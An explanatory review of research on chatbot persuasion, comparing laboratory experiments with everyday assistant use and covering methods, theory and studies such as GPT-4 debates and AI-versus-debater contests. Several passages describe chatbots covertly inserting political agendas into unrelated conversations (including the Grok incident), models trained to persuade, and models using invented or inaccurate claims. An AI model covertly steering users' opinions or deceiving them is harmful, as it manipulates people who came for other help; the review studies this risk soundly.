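# AI persuasion in the laboratory and in everyday conversation

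## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

AI persuasion occurs when text written by an artificial intelligence system changes people's attitudes. The system is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a program that runs on a large language model and replies to what its user types. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on AI persuasion since 2022. In many, they pay people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. A few minutes of conversation can change participants' average opinion considerably, even on political questions. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider the laboratory effects well demonstrated but the real-world evidence limited.

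Most people use chatbots for tasks such as redrafting a letter or scaling down a recipe, not to argue, and they keep coming back for months, often to the same chatbot. Researchers know far less about how a chatbot with a point of view would affect these people than about how it affects people paid to talk with one in a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared the two situations and found that eight weeks of persuasion slipped into people's own chatbot use moved opinion about a tenth as far as one paid conversation. That was one experiment on one policy, and whether laboratory results in general predict what happens in daily use is still an open question. Following the evidence requires a few ideas from experimental social science.

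### A laboratory study and an ordinary week

A typical laboratory study takes place inside an online questionnaire and runs like this:

1. Researchers recruit adults from an online panel, a pool of people who answer questionnaires for money.
2. Each participant rates an attitude, for instance agreement from 0 to 100 with the claim that the government should tax sugary drinks. Some researchers also ask for reasons in writing and feed them to the chatbot, as Smithsonian magazine reports of an experiment with Trump and Harris supporters.
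3. Software assigns each participant at random to a treatment group or a control group.
4. The treatment group talks with a chatbot that argues for one side. The control group has a chat of similar length about something harmless, such as impressions of autumn. In the Trump and Harris experiment the conversation took about six minutes.
5. Everyone rates the same claim again.
6. The researchers compare the two groups.

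The control chat is needed because people answer a little differently the second time even if nobody has argued with them, and some may warm to any proposal after a pleasant exchange. Suppose the treatment group's average rating rises from 50 to 58 and the control group's from 50 to 51. The persuasive effect, the average difference in attitude that the assignment made, is then 8 minus 1, or 7 points. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because chance alone decided who got which chat. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of this literature by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, found that nearly all experimenters take the second rating straight after the conversation and few contact participants again later.

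A conversation of this kind is called an assigned conversation if the participant is told what topic to discuss. If it also has fixed sides, turns or stages, it is called a structured debate.

In an everyday conversation, the user chooses the topic and can stop at any point. In one week somebody might ask for a politer version of an email to a landlord, compare two phone contracts, describe a rash and plan a few days in Portugal. Politics comes up only occasionally. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, showing that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before congressional elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and one in ten thousand was a request for advice on how to vote. At the 5.75% rate, a person who has ten conversations a week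 would have roughly one political conversation a fortnight. This average probably combines some people who talk about politics constantly with many who never do.

A chatbot with an agenda would therefore have to wait until it could raise its topic without seeming out of place. The email to the landlord might give it a chance to mention rent control, but the rash would not. Exposure means whether, and how often, a person encounters the persuasive content. Researchers guarantee exposure in an assigned conversation, but in everyday use it depends on what the user wants.

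### What counts as persuasion

Most of these experiments measure attitudes, meaning a person's stance towards a policy, a candidate or a group. Some measure beliefs instead, meaning what a person accepts as true, for example that a conspiracy took place. Researchers use similar rating scales for both and call both kinds of result persuasion.

Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing people judge a message to be. Researchers measure it by asking people how convincing a message is, or which of two messages is stronger. These ratings are easy to collect, but Noels and colleagues class them as proxies because a reader can rate an argument highly without changing their opinion. A high rating is a reason to run an experiment on attitudes, but it can't replace one.

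A change in attitude may not change behaviour. A person may come to like a policy better but never vote, give money or change a habit because of it. In the experiment with Trump and Harris supporters, chatbots made people warmer towards the candidate they opposed but seldom changed how they planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Voting plans are themselves intentions, which predict action imperfectly. Experimenters sometimes record real choices, such as donations or answers in a quiz with prize money, but self-reports are much easier to get.

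Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for manipulation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. Other authors use the word persuasion only for the rational kind. Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, a chatbot that lists only the true facts that support its side is a borderline case. An attitude scale does not help to distinguish them, because a shift of 7 points looks the same whether sound evidence or invented statistics produced it.

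Overt and covert persuasion are easier to tell apart. Persuasion is overt when it is clearly the point of the conversation, and covert when the chatbot slips it into a conversation about something else. Either kind may use true or false claims.

### Points, percentage points and standard deviations

Researchers use different scales, so they often convert their results into standard deviation (SD) units. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers in a sample spread around their average. Dividing the effect by it gives a number that readers can compare across studies:

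effect in SD units = difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation of the attitude

If opinions on the drinks tax have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, a 5-point effect is 0.2 SD. On a question where people mostly agree and the SD is only 10 points, the same effect would be 0.5 SD. A large effect in SD units can therefore come from a large change in opinion or from a sample that already mostly agreed.

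Percentage points are more intuitive but easier to misread. They can refer to the share of people on one side of a yes-or-no question or to movement along a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, and the summary table in Bengio and colleagues has both kinds in one column. Average agreement can rise by 10 points because everyone moved a little, with hardly anyone crossing the middle, so such a rise does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

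The conversion can also go the other way. The single overt conversation that Velez and colleagues tested had an effect of 0.36 SD, about half a point on a five-point scale. When they counted support for a monthly basic income of $1,500 as a "yes" vote and every other answer as a "no", the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. A yes-or-no count changes only when people cross the line between the two answers, so a modest average shift can change it a lot if many people started close to that line.

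### Kinds of study and how far their results carry

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, which are randomised studies inside an online questionnaire that participants usually finish in one sitting. A field experiment is also randomised, but people encounter the treatment during ordinary activity, such as using a chatbot for their own errands. A longitudinal study measures the same people several times over days, weeks or months. A survey experiment can also have a longitudinal part, for example if researchers contact the participants again a month later. The researchers can then calculate durability, the share of the immediate effect that remains. An effect of 10 points that has shrunk to 4 after a month has a durability of 40%.

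Random assignment gives a study internal validity, which is good reason to think that the treatment caused the difference among these participants. External validity is a separate matter. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a research network for political scientists, defines it by whether a causal relationship still holds when the people, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, add time to these four. They also add mechanisms, the processes by which a treatment has its effect. The five parts look like this for chatbot persuasion:

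| Part | Typical survey experiment | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| People | Panel members, including many who would never discuss politics with a chatbot | Whoever raises a subject that offers an opening |
| Treatment | One sustained argument from an unfamiliar chatbot | Perhaps a passing remark, repeated over weeks, from a chatbot the user knows |
| Outcome | A rating in a questionnaire minutes later | Opinions, votes and purchases weeks or months later |
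| Setting | A paid task | The user's own errand |
| Time | The models and habits of the month of the study | Newer models, and users with more experience of them |

Findley and colleagues put the problem as a sum. In simplified form:

result of the study = effect of interest + internal biases + sample bias + variable bias

Sound random assignment removes the internal biases but not sample bias or variable bias. Sample bias arises when the people, setting or time in the study differ from the ones of interest in ways that alter the effect. Variable bias arises when the treatment or outcome in the study is a stand-in for the real one. Recruiting more participants makes the result more precise but leaves both biases in place, so a very large survey experiment can measure the effect of assigned conversations precisely and still be a poor estimate of the effect of everyday use, either too high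 or too low.

The parts can also interact. A finding might hold when only the outcome changes and when only the year changes, but fail when both change. Moving from an assigned conversation to everyday use changes all five parts together, so testing them one at a time may not be enough.

### Assignment and exposure

When people use a chatbot as they please, some of those researchers meant to persuade never see the message. Researchers can then report two effects. Suppose they give 1,000 people a chatbot instructed to persuade and another 1,000 the same chatbot without that instruction. After a month, the groups differ by 2 points on a 100-point scale. This difference is the intent-to-treat effect, which compares everyone by the group they were assigned to, whatever happened afterwards.

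The chat logs then show that the chatbot argued its case to only 500 of the first 1,000, and to nobody in the other group. If the 500 who never met the message did not move, the 500 who did must account for the whole difference:

0.5 × 4 points + 0.5 × 0 points = 2 points

The effect among the exposed is therefore 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect, where compliers are people who would receive the treatment if assigned to it but not otherwise. Simply comparing the 500 exposed people with everyone else would be misleading, because exposure depended on what people chose to talk about, and those who ask a chatbot about wages or rent may well have held different opinions from the start.

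The division assumes that assignment has an effect only through exposure. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* calls this the exclusion restriction. It could fail with a chatbot because the instruction might affect the choice of sources or the tone of replies even in conversations that the researchers log as free of persuasion. If the supposedly unexposed half moved by 1 point, the exposed half moved by only 3, and the estimate of 4 is too high.

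Some people in the control group may meet the same arguments, for example by asking about the policy themselves. Researchers then divide by the difference in exposure between the groups. If 60% were exposed in one group and 10% in the other, they divide by 0.5. They must also assume that the instruction did not drive anyone away from the message. A user who found the chatbot pushy and stopped discussing money with it would break that assumption.

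The division doesn't show how much persuasion each person received, since someone who saw one sentence counts as exposed just like someone who saw ten long arguments. It also doesn't make the estimate more certain, because when half the group is exposed, the margin of error roughly doubles along with the effect. The result holds only for the compliers in that study. A chatbot that used different opportunities to persuade would reach different people, who might be easier or harder to persuade.

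In a survey experiment the two effects are nearly the same, because almost everyone assigned to the conversation has it. The result therefore estimates the effect of persuasion on the people it reaches. Forecasting the average change across all users of a chatbot requires multiplying that effect by the share of users the message would reach. If it reaches one user in a hundred, a 4-point effect moves the average by 0.04 points. Even this calculation is accurate only if a passing remark in a chat about rent persuades as much as a whole conversation about the issue in question.

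## Theory: why effects could shrink or grow outside the laboratory

Long before chatbots existed, persuasion looked stronger in experiments than in ordinary life. By the 1950s, psychologists who exposed people to a message and then questioned them often measured large changes in opinion, while survey researchers who interviewed people about the mass media found that few had changed their minds. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland argued that the results were compatible because the researchers were studying different situations.

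Hovland pointed to several differences between experiments and surveys. Experimenters had a captive audience, whereas people at home mostly chose messages they already agreed with. Experimenters measured opinions soon after the message, while survey researchers often waited much longer. Experimenters also tended to pick issues on which opinions were easy to change, while survey researchers asked about matters such as voting, on which many people had firm views. In daily life, people also discussed messages with friends and family, which could strengthen or undo the effect. Much of this also applies to studies that pay people to talk with chatbots.

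Part of the gap came from weaknesses in the surveys. *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects* (Iyengar and Simon, 2000) points out that survey researchers relied on people's own reports of which campaign messages they had seen. In one set of experiments, more than half of the participants could not recall an advertisement they had watched 30 minutes earlier. Other people report seeing messages they never saw. Both errors put people in the wrong group, which makes the difference between exposed and unexposed people look smaller. A weak effect in a survey is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory result was wrong. Chatbot researchers have an advantage because chat logs record what appeared on the user's screen.

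### The same message in two settings

Hovland compared different studies of different topics. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared survey experiments with news coverage of the same two American government announcements: a 2007 warning about the finances of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and the 2008 launch of a new citizenship test. Before the announcements, they ran three survey experiments in which a random group read the main facts that the news would soon carry. Afterwards, they surveyed people who had not read that text. To estimate the effect of the news coverage, they took the change among people likely to have seen it and subtracted the change among everyone else.

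The announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. In one sample, the share of people who knew that Medicare would run short of money before Social Security, the public pension programme, was 47% before the warning and 45% after it. But among people likely to have seen the coverage, the share who knew the facts rose by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in the survey experiments. Their beliefs, for example about whether Medicare was in crisis, moved by an average of 1 point, compared with 7 in the experiments.

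These estimates are rough. One group of likely viewers had only 53 people, and Barabas and Jerit call the differences between the settings large but statistically marginal. Still, when only exposed people were counted, the gap shrank much more for knowledge than for beliefs, where it barely narrowed, which suggests that exposure does not fully explain the gap.

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, randomly assigned 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, to either a laboratory study or a field experiment. They offered the laboratory half $30 to come to a university campus, where a random group read four articles on state politics from recent Sunday papers. In the field half, a random group received the same papers free at home, and everyone was sent a questionnaire by post. Only 417 people came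 to the laboratory, and 1,135 returned the postal questionnaire.

All four articles covered the state's governor negatively. In the laboratory, 23% of those who had read the articles approved of the governor, compared with 32% of the control group. In the field, approval was 27% with the newspaper and 26% without it. Across 17 questions, laboratory effects were on average about 3 percentage points larger, ignoring their direction. Random noise inflates averages that ignore direction, especially in the smaller laboratory group. But the gap was close to zero on questions that the articles did not cover and grew with the number of articles that covered a question, which noise alone would not produce.

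Timing may explain part of the gap. The two settings showed statistically significant differences on four questions, but three of those differences lost significance when Jerit and colleagues counted only the field participants who had replied within the first week. Those people chose when to reply, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison. The treatments also differed. The laboratory group read four selected articles, while the field group got a whole newspaper to read or ignore. A chatbot's remark about politics in the middle of a long answer about something else is more like the newspaper than the selected articles.

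### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller offered a general account of such gaps in a 1992 book on public opinion. For a message to change an opinion, a person must first receive it, meaning that they come across it and take it in, and then accept it:

chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Zaller argued that people who are more likely to receive a political message are often less likely to accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know more, which helps them reject the ones they dislike. People who ignore politics might accept more of what they hear, but they receive little. The largest changes in opinion can therefore occur among people in between. Zaller also thought that people seldom have a finished opinion. When an interviewer asks for one, they form an answer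 from whatever considerations come to mind, and an argument they read a few minutes earlier comes to mind easily.

With a chatbot, reception depends first on an opening, a natural moment to raise the topic. The chatbot must then use it. Adding the fading of the effect over time gives a product of four factors:

average effect = chance that an opening arises × chance that the chatbot uses it × effect of the message × share remaining when researchers measure attitudes

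Suppose that a company instructs its chatbot to argue for a tax on sugary drinks and that researchers measure users' opinions on a 100-point scale two months later. All the numbers here are invented:

| Factor | Laboratory | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an opening arises | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the chatbot uses it | 1 | 0.4 |
| Effect of the message | 6 points | 6 points |
| Share remaining at measurement | 1 | 0.5 |
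| Average effect | 6 points | 0.3 points |

Experimenters assign the topic and tell the chatbot to argue about it, which sets the first two factors to one, or very nearly. They ask for the second rating within minutes, which keeps the last factor near one. They estimate only the effect of the message. In this example, the laboratory result is twenty times the everyday one, even though the message has the same effect in both settings.

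The message may not work equally well, because the people who offer openings may differ from everyone else. Suppose that the quarter of users who bring up food or taxes have strong views already and would move by only 3 points, while the other three quarters would move by 7. An experimenter who puts the message to everyone finds the average:

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 7 = 6 points

The correct figure for everyday use is 3 points, so a forecast based on the laboratory result would be double what it should be, even if the other factors were right. Such a forecast could also be too low, for instance if people raise a topic because they are undecided and want help.

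### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Persuasion could be weaker outside the laboratory because most people have other things to do than discuss politics with a chatbot. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, argues that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. Because attention is hard to get, estimates of the cost per persuaded voter include the cost of reaching people. Velez and colleagues quote a similar caution from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that long, information-dense conversations persuaded best but did not know whether people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey.

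The attention argument is strongest for a political campaign that has to attract strangers to its own chatbot. A company whose assistant already has millions of users has their attention, but they come for their own purposes, so the company has to change the subject. Doing this crudely is risky. In May 2025, people noticed when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot that raises a topic unprompted may also lose users. A cautious operator would therefore pass up many chances to raise a topic, which lowers the second factor.

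Messages may also persuade less in everyday use because people read them less closely. Participants in an experiment have set time aside and have little else on the screen, whereas somebody who wants a recipe may skim the rest of the reply. Barabas and Jerit quote the political scientist Donald Kinder, who complained that experimenters remove a major obstacle to persuasion, "an inattentive audience, lost in the affairs of private life". Participants also know that researchers are studying them, and Jerit and colleagues suspect that this makes them read more carefully than usual. Some may also guess which answer the researchers want.

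Over the following weeks, people hear other views. Iyengar and Simon argue that opposing messages offset each other in most election campaigns, so persuasion should be visible mainly when one side has far more money or skill. Jones and Bergen suggest that AI-written arguments on both sides of an issue could also cancel out. But opponents can only answer messages they know about. A party can watch its rival's television advertisement and reply to it, but it can't see what a chatbot has told people in private. Friends, family and the news might still happen to counter what the chatbot said.

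### Reasons to expect larger effects

People may trust the assistant they use every day more than a chatbot they encounter in a questionnaire. If it has been right about their boiler and their tax return, they have less reason to check its claims about rent control. Jones and Bergen suggest that people who treat chatbots as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners might come to defer to them.

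A familiar assistant may also remember the user's job, family and worries. It can ask for more information and wait to make an argument until it knows enough to present it well. It is unclear how much more persuasive this would make it. In a large British experiment that Felix Simon describes, tailoring replies to participants' attitudes and demographics made little difference. But a year of conversations contains far more about a person than their age, sex and opinions on a few issues, so that result does not rule out a larger effect when an assistant has known a user for a long time.

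People may also be less wary in everyday use. A participant in an overt debate knows to look for flaws in the chatbot's argument, but someone who asks about household budgets has less warning that a passing remark in the answer could persuade them. Krugman (1965) similarly argued that repeated television advertising about unimportant things can have an effect because viewers are not involved enough to resist it. Political opinions may be different, since many people care more about them than about consumer products. The argument applies best to policies that users have hardly thought about.

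Suspicion of a persuader can fade, too. Hovland and Weiss (1951) describe earlier research in which some changes of opinion were larger after a delay than straight after the message, a pattern known as the sleeper effect. One explanation was that people at first discounted the message because they distrusted the speaker's motives, then later remembered it but forgot why they had distrusted it. If this happened after an overt conversation with a chatbot, the effect would grow over time, and a measurement within minutes would be too low. The sleeper effect would matter less for a trusted assistant, because the user would have little distrust to forget.

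Repetition could matter more than any of this. Most laboratory participants have one conversation, but an assistant could return to a subject for months. Jones and Bergen cite psychological research suggesting that people find an argument more believable just because they have encountered it before. If effects added up, ten remarks with a 1-point effect each would have the same total effect as one conversation with a 10-point effect. The total would probably be smaller, because the tenth remark may contain little that is new and the effects of the early ones may have faded by then.

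An operator could also push on many topics at once. If each of twenty topics had a 5% chance of coming up in a given week, independently of the others, the chance that at least one came up would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A chatbot that would seldom have a chance to persuade someone on any particular topic could have a chance on at least one topic in most weeks. Researchers who asked about a single policy would miss most of the resulting influence. But persuasion spread over twenty topics might not move anyone far on any of them. These small shifts would matter most if they all favoured the same party.

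Companies could also train chatbots specifically to persuade, whereas many experimenters give an ordinary model written instructions. One method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model during training for replies that achieve a goal, here changing the reader's opinion. Jones and Bergen note that the operator of a popular service could collect feedback very quickly, much as advertisers test slogans on web users. A chatbot without this training might therefore persuade much less in the laboratory than a determined company's chatbot could with the same number of opportunities.

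A stronger message can make up for low exposure only up to a point. In the sugary drinks example, the chatbot reaches a tenth of users and half of the effect fades. Matching the laboratory average of 6 points would require an immediate shift of 120 points among the people it reached, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. To match the laboratory result, the operator would have to reach more people as well as persuade them better.

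### Observations that would separate the explanations

A small average effect in everyday use could have very different causes. If the chatbot rarely found an opening, its operator could redesign the app to create more of them, and the effect might grow. If people met the message often and paid no attention, more openings would do little. Researchers therefore have to measure the factors separately, and each suggested reason predicts something different:

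| Suggested reason | Error in the laboratory estimate | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People avoid the topic | Too high | Chat logs contain few openings, but people who meet the message move about as far as laboratory participants |
| Divided attention | Too high | The same argument has less effect inside a reply about something else than on its own |
| Competing voices | Too high | The effect shrinks more among people randomly assigned to hear the other side afterwards |
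| Early measurement | Too high | The effect is much smaller after some weeks than after some minutes |
| Trust | Too low | The same argument has more effect when it comes from the user's own assistant than from an unfamiliar chatbot |
| Memory of the user | Too low | An assistant persuades better with access to past conversations than without it |
| Lowered guard | Too low | An argument has more effect when users do not know that the chatbot is trying to persuade them |
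| Repetition | Too low | The effect grows with the number of times the chatbot raises the topic |
| Many topics at once | Too low | Attitudes on many issues shift slightly in the same direction |
| Persuasion training | Too low | A model trained to persuade has more effect in everyday use than one with only a written instruction |

Researchers can't tell from chat logs alone how repetition affects persuasion, because people's choice of topics affects both whether they see any remarks and how many. They would have to randomly assign people to different numbers of remarks, for example by letting the chatbot raise the topic once with one group and at every opportunity with another.

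## Single-session experiments and structured debates

Survey experiments estimate how a message affects someone who is reading it. In some, participants have to defend a side in a debate, but most of the recent large ones assign participants to conversations without sides.

### Debates with assigned sides

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known debate experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 American adults through Prolific, an online panel, and paid each about $3 for roughly 16 minutes. Software gave each participant a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue regardless of their own view. The opponent was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Both sides had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Some opponents received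 the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before they knew their side, and again after the debate.

When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated another person. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio of 1.81 corresponds to a probability of 1.81 ÷ 2.81, or 64%. This means that GPT-4 was more persuasive in about 64% of comparisons between a debate against it and a debate against a person, ignoring ties, not that it persuaded 81% more people. Without the personal data, GPT-4 had a smaller lead that could easily have been due to chance.

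The personal data may not have mattered. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it, but they had made a calculation error. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026), the difference is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07), and they say this comparison can't establish that personalisation helped.

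The experiment also had no control group that chatted about a harmless topic, so it compares GPT-4 with human debaters and does not measure a persuasive effect in the usual sense. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, gives the average changes in opinion on the five-point scale. Opinions moved 0.22 points away from the opponent's side after debates between two people, and 0.14 points towards it after debates against GPT-4 with personal data. More than half of the 0.36-point gap therefore came from people hardening their views against human opponents.

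Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote down their own arguments before they read their opponent's. A debate would then combine two effects:

change towards the opponent = effect of the opponent's arguments − effect of one's own arguments

Someone who asks a chatbot to explain rent control has no side to defend, so the second effect should be small or absent. Results from a debate could therefore underestimate how much the chatbot's arguments would persuade that person.

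Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) discuss the same problem in *Tailored Truths*. In their experiment, 33 people each took part in four debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and read two written arguments. Participants argued for the side they already favoured and had to write at least 50 words at each stage. Timm and colleagues suggest that this effort may lead people to think of new reasons for their original view, and that people whose opinion starts to shift halfway through must keep arguing for their first position. They expect a looser dialogue, in which the two sides can come to agree, to be more persuasive.

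Their data fit this suggestion but can't confirm it. Participants moved towards the chatbot's side in 43% of ordinary debates, compared with 46% of cases in which they only read an argument by the same model. The margins of error were about 17 percentage points. The rate was highest, at 51%, in debates where several copies of the model planned each reply together and used invented statistics aimed at the participant. For debates, the software randomly assigned a side to people who began neutral. These people made up only 8% of the interactions but 44% of those in which opinions moved away from the chatbot's side. They may have talked themselves into their assigned side. They also had more room to move, since someone who starts at the end of the scale can't become more extreme.

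A debate could also increase persuasion. Participants have to read the other side closely enough to answer it, and they may think harder about the question than they would on their own. This could make the chatbot more persuasive if its arguments are good. Neither experiment separated these influences, which would require giving some participants the same arguments without asking them to defend a side.

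Salvi and colleagues also restricted the AI by telling GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, much less than chatbots usually write. They describe their results as a proof of concept "rather than a realistic evaluation" of the AI's persuasiveness in real-world settings, and note that real online discussions have no fixed stages.

### Conversations on an assigned topic

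*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations without the sides and stages of a structured debate. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models that argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants could send between two and ten messages. They rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

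The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and seven turns on average, although participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee. The researchers take this as a sign that people found the discussions engaging, but it is weak evidence about users who come to a chatbot for something else.

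The effects seem smaller when people have firm opinions. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) includes the experiment with Trump and Harris supporters described earlier. The researchers randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American presidential election of 2024 or the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, one referee summarises an earlier version of the paper with only the American experiments. More than 2,000 people took part in the presidential experiment, and the effects were typically 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

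This is about a quarter of the average effect in the British experiments. The two sets of studies also differ in country, models and length, so the topic may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains some of it, because nearly every American voter already had an opinion of Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues picked the issues for their first experiment partly because the public was neither strongly for nor strongly against them, which left room for opinions to change. Hovland noticed in 1959 that experimenters tended to choose such issues.

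Even a shift of a few points is large for a political campaign. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers usually find for video advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and also found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive. These comparisons don't account for how much harder it is to get voters into a conversation than to show them an advertisement.

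One *Nature* referee raised a related doubt, pointing out that people who agree to talk with a chatbot for several minutes may be more open to new arguments than others, and that distraction, cynicism or reluctance could weaken the effect in a real campaign. Nature Asia (2025), in its summary for journalists, adds that it is not clear whether the effects would recur in real political environments, and that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this may have put them on their guard.

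### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired people live with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. In a 2023 meta-analysis they cite, earlier AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and newer ones had mostly competed against ordinary online workers. This study used much stronger opponents, including 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

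Although some of the persuaders were debaters, these were assigned conversations. The people they tried to persuade had no side to defend and could stop after two turns. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The AI moved opinion by about 13 to 14 points more than this control chat, and every group of human persuaders did worse:

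| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed people's views, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported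 it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The format favored the AI. The human persuaders had to type, could not paste in prepared text and could not start a reply while they waited for their partner's. Canvassers, who ask strangers for donations or support, normally rely on speech and personal contact. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. For everyday use, the size and causes of the AI's own effect matter more than how it compares with humans.

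### The role of long, dense replies

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying many facts and much evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which invites people to talk about their experiences.

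Fact-checkers, most of them AI models checked against human professionals, counted the verifiable claims in each conversation, a measure the researchers call information density. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by roughly 0.3 points for each extra claim, but their claims tended to be less accurate. When one recent version of GPT-4o used the fact-heavy strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The errors themselves do not seem to have increased persuasion, since a model that the researchers told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

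A strategy changes more about a reply than the number of facts in it, so these comparisons do not prove that the facts caused the effect. In the 2026 contest, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. As a more direct test, Hackenburg and colleagues held one group of AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

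The AI lost its lead but kept most of its effect. It was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who had moved opinion by 9.7 points. A rough calculation shows how much text this took:

- Normal AI: 6.5 turns × 294 words ≈ 1,900 words, with an effect of about 14 points
- Restricted AI: 6.4 turns × 55 words ≈ 350 words, with an effect of about 10 points

Less than a fifth of the words produced about 70% of the effect, so the first few hundred words seem to matter much more than the next thousand. Long, dense replies account for the largest effects, but a chatbot can change opinions in an assigned conversation without them.

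The researchers changed length and speed together, so the test does not show exactly which feature mattered. A wait of a minute and a half may have made people lose interest. Participants rated the restricted AI as less enjoyable and less understanding, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far, which suggests that information mattered more.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that coached debaters made only four or five. They matched the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims. They may have chosen better facts or connected them better to what the other person had written. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims go with more persuasion. Each claim might add a little, having more claims might make it more likely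 that one appeals to the reader, or people might treat a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case.

Conversation also adds to the persuasive effect, though perhaps less than one would expect. In two of the 2025 experiments, some participants read a single 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that these messages moved opinion by roughly 6 to 7 points, and that conversations with the same models moved it by about 3 to 3.6 points more. The message alone therefore had around two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Part of the remaining third could come from the additional facts in a longer exchange. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages designed to make people think through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The gain from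 conversation may depend on how the chatbot uses the extra turns.

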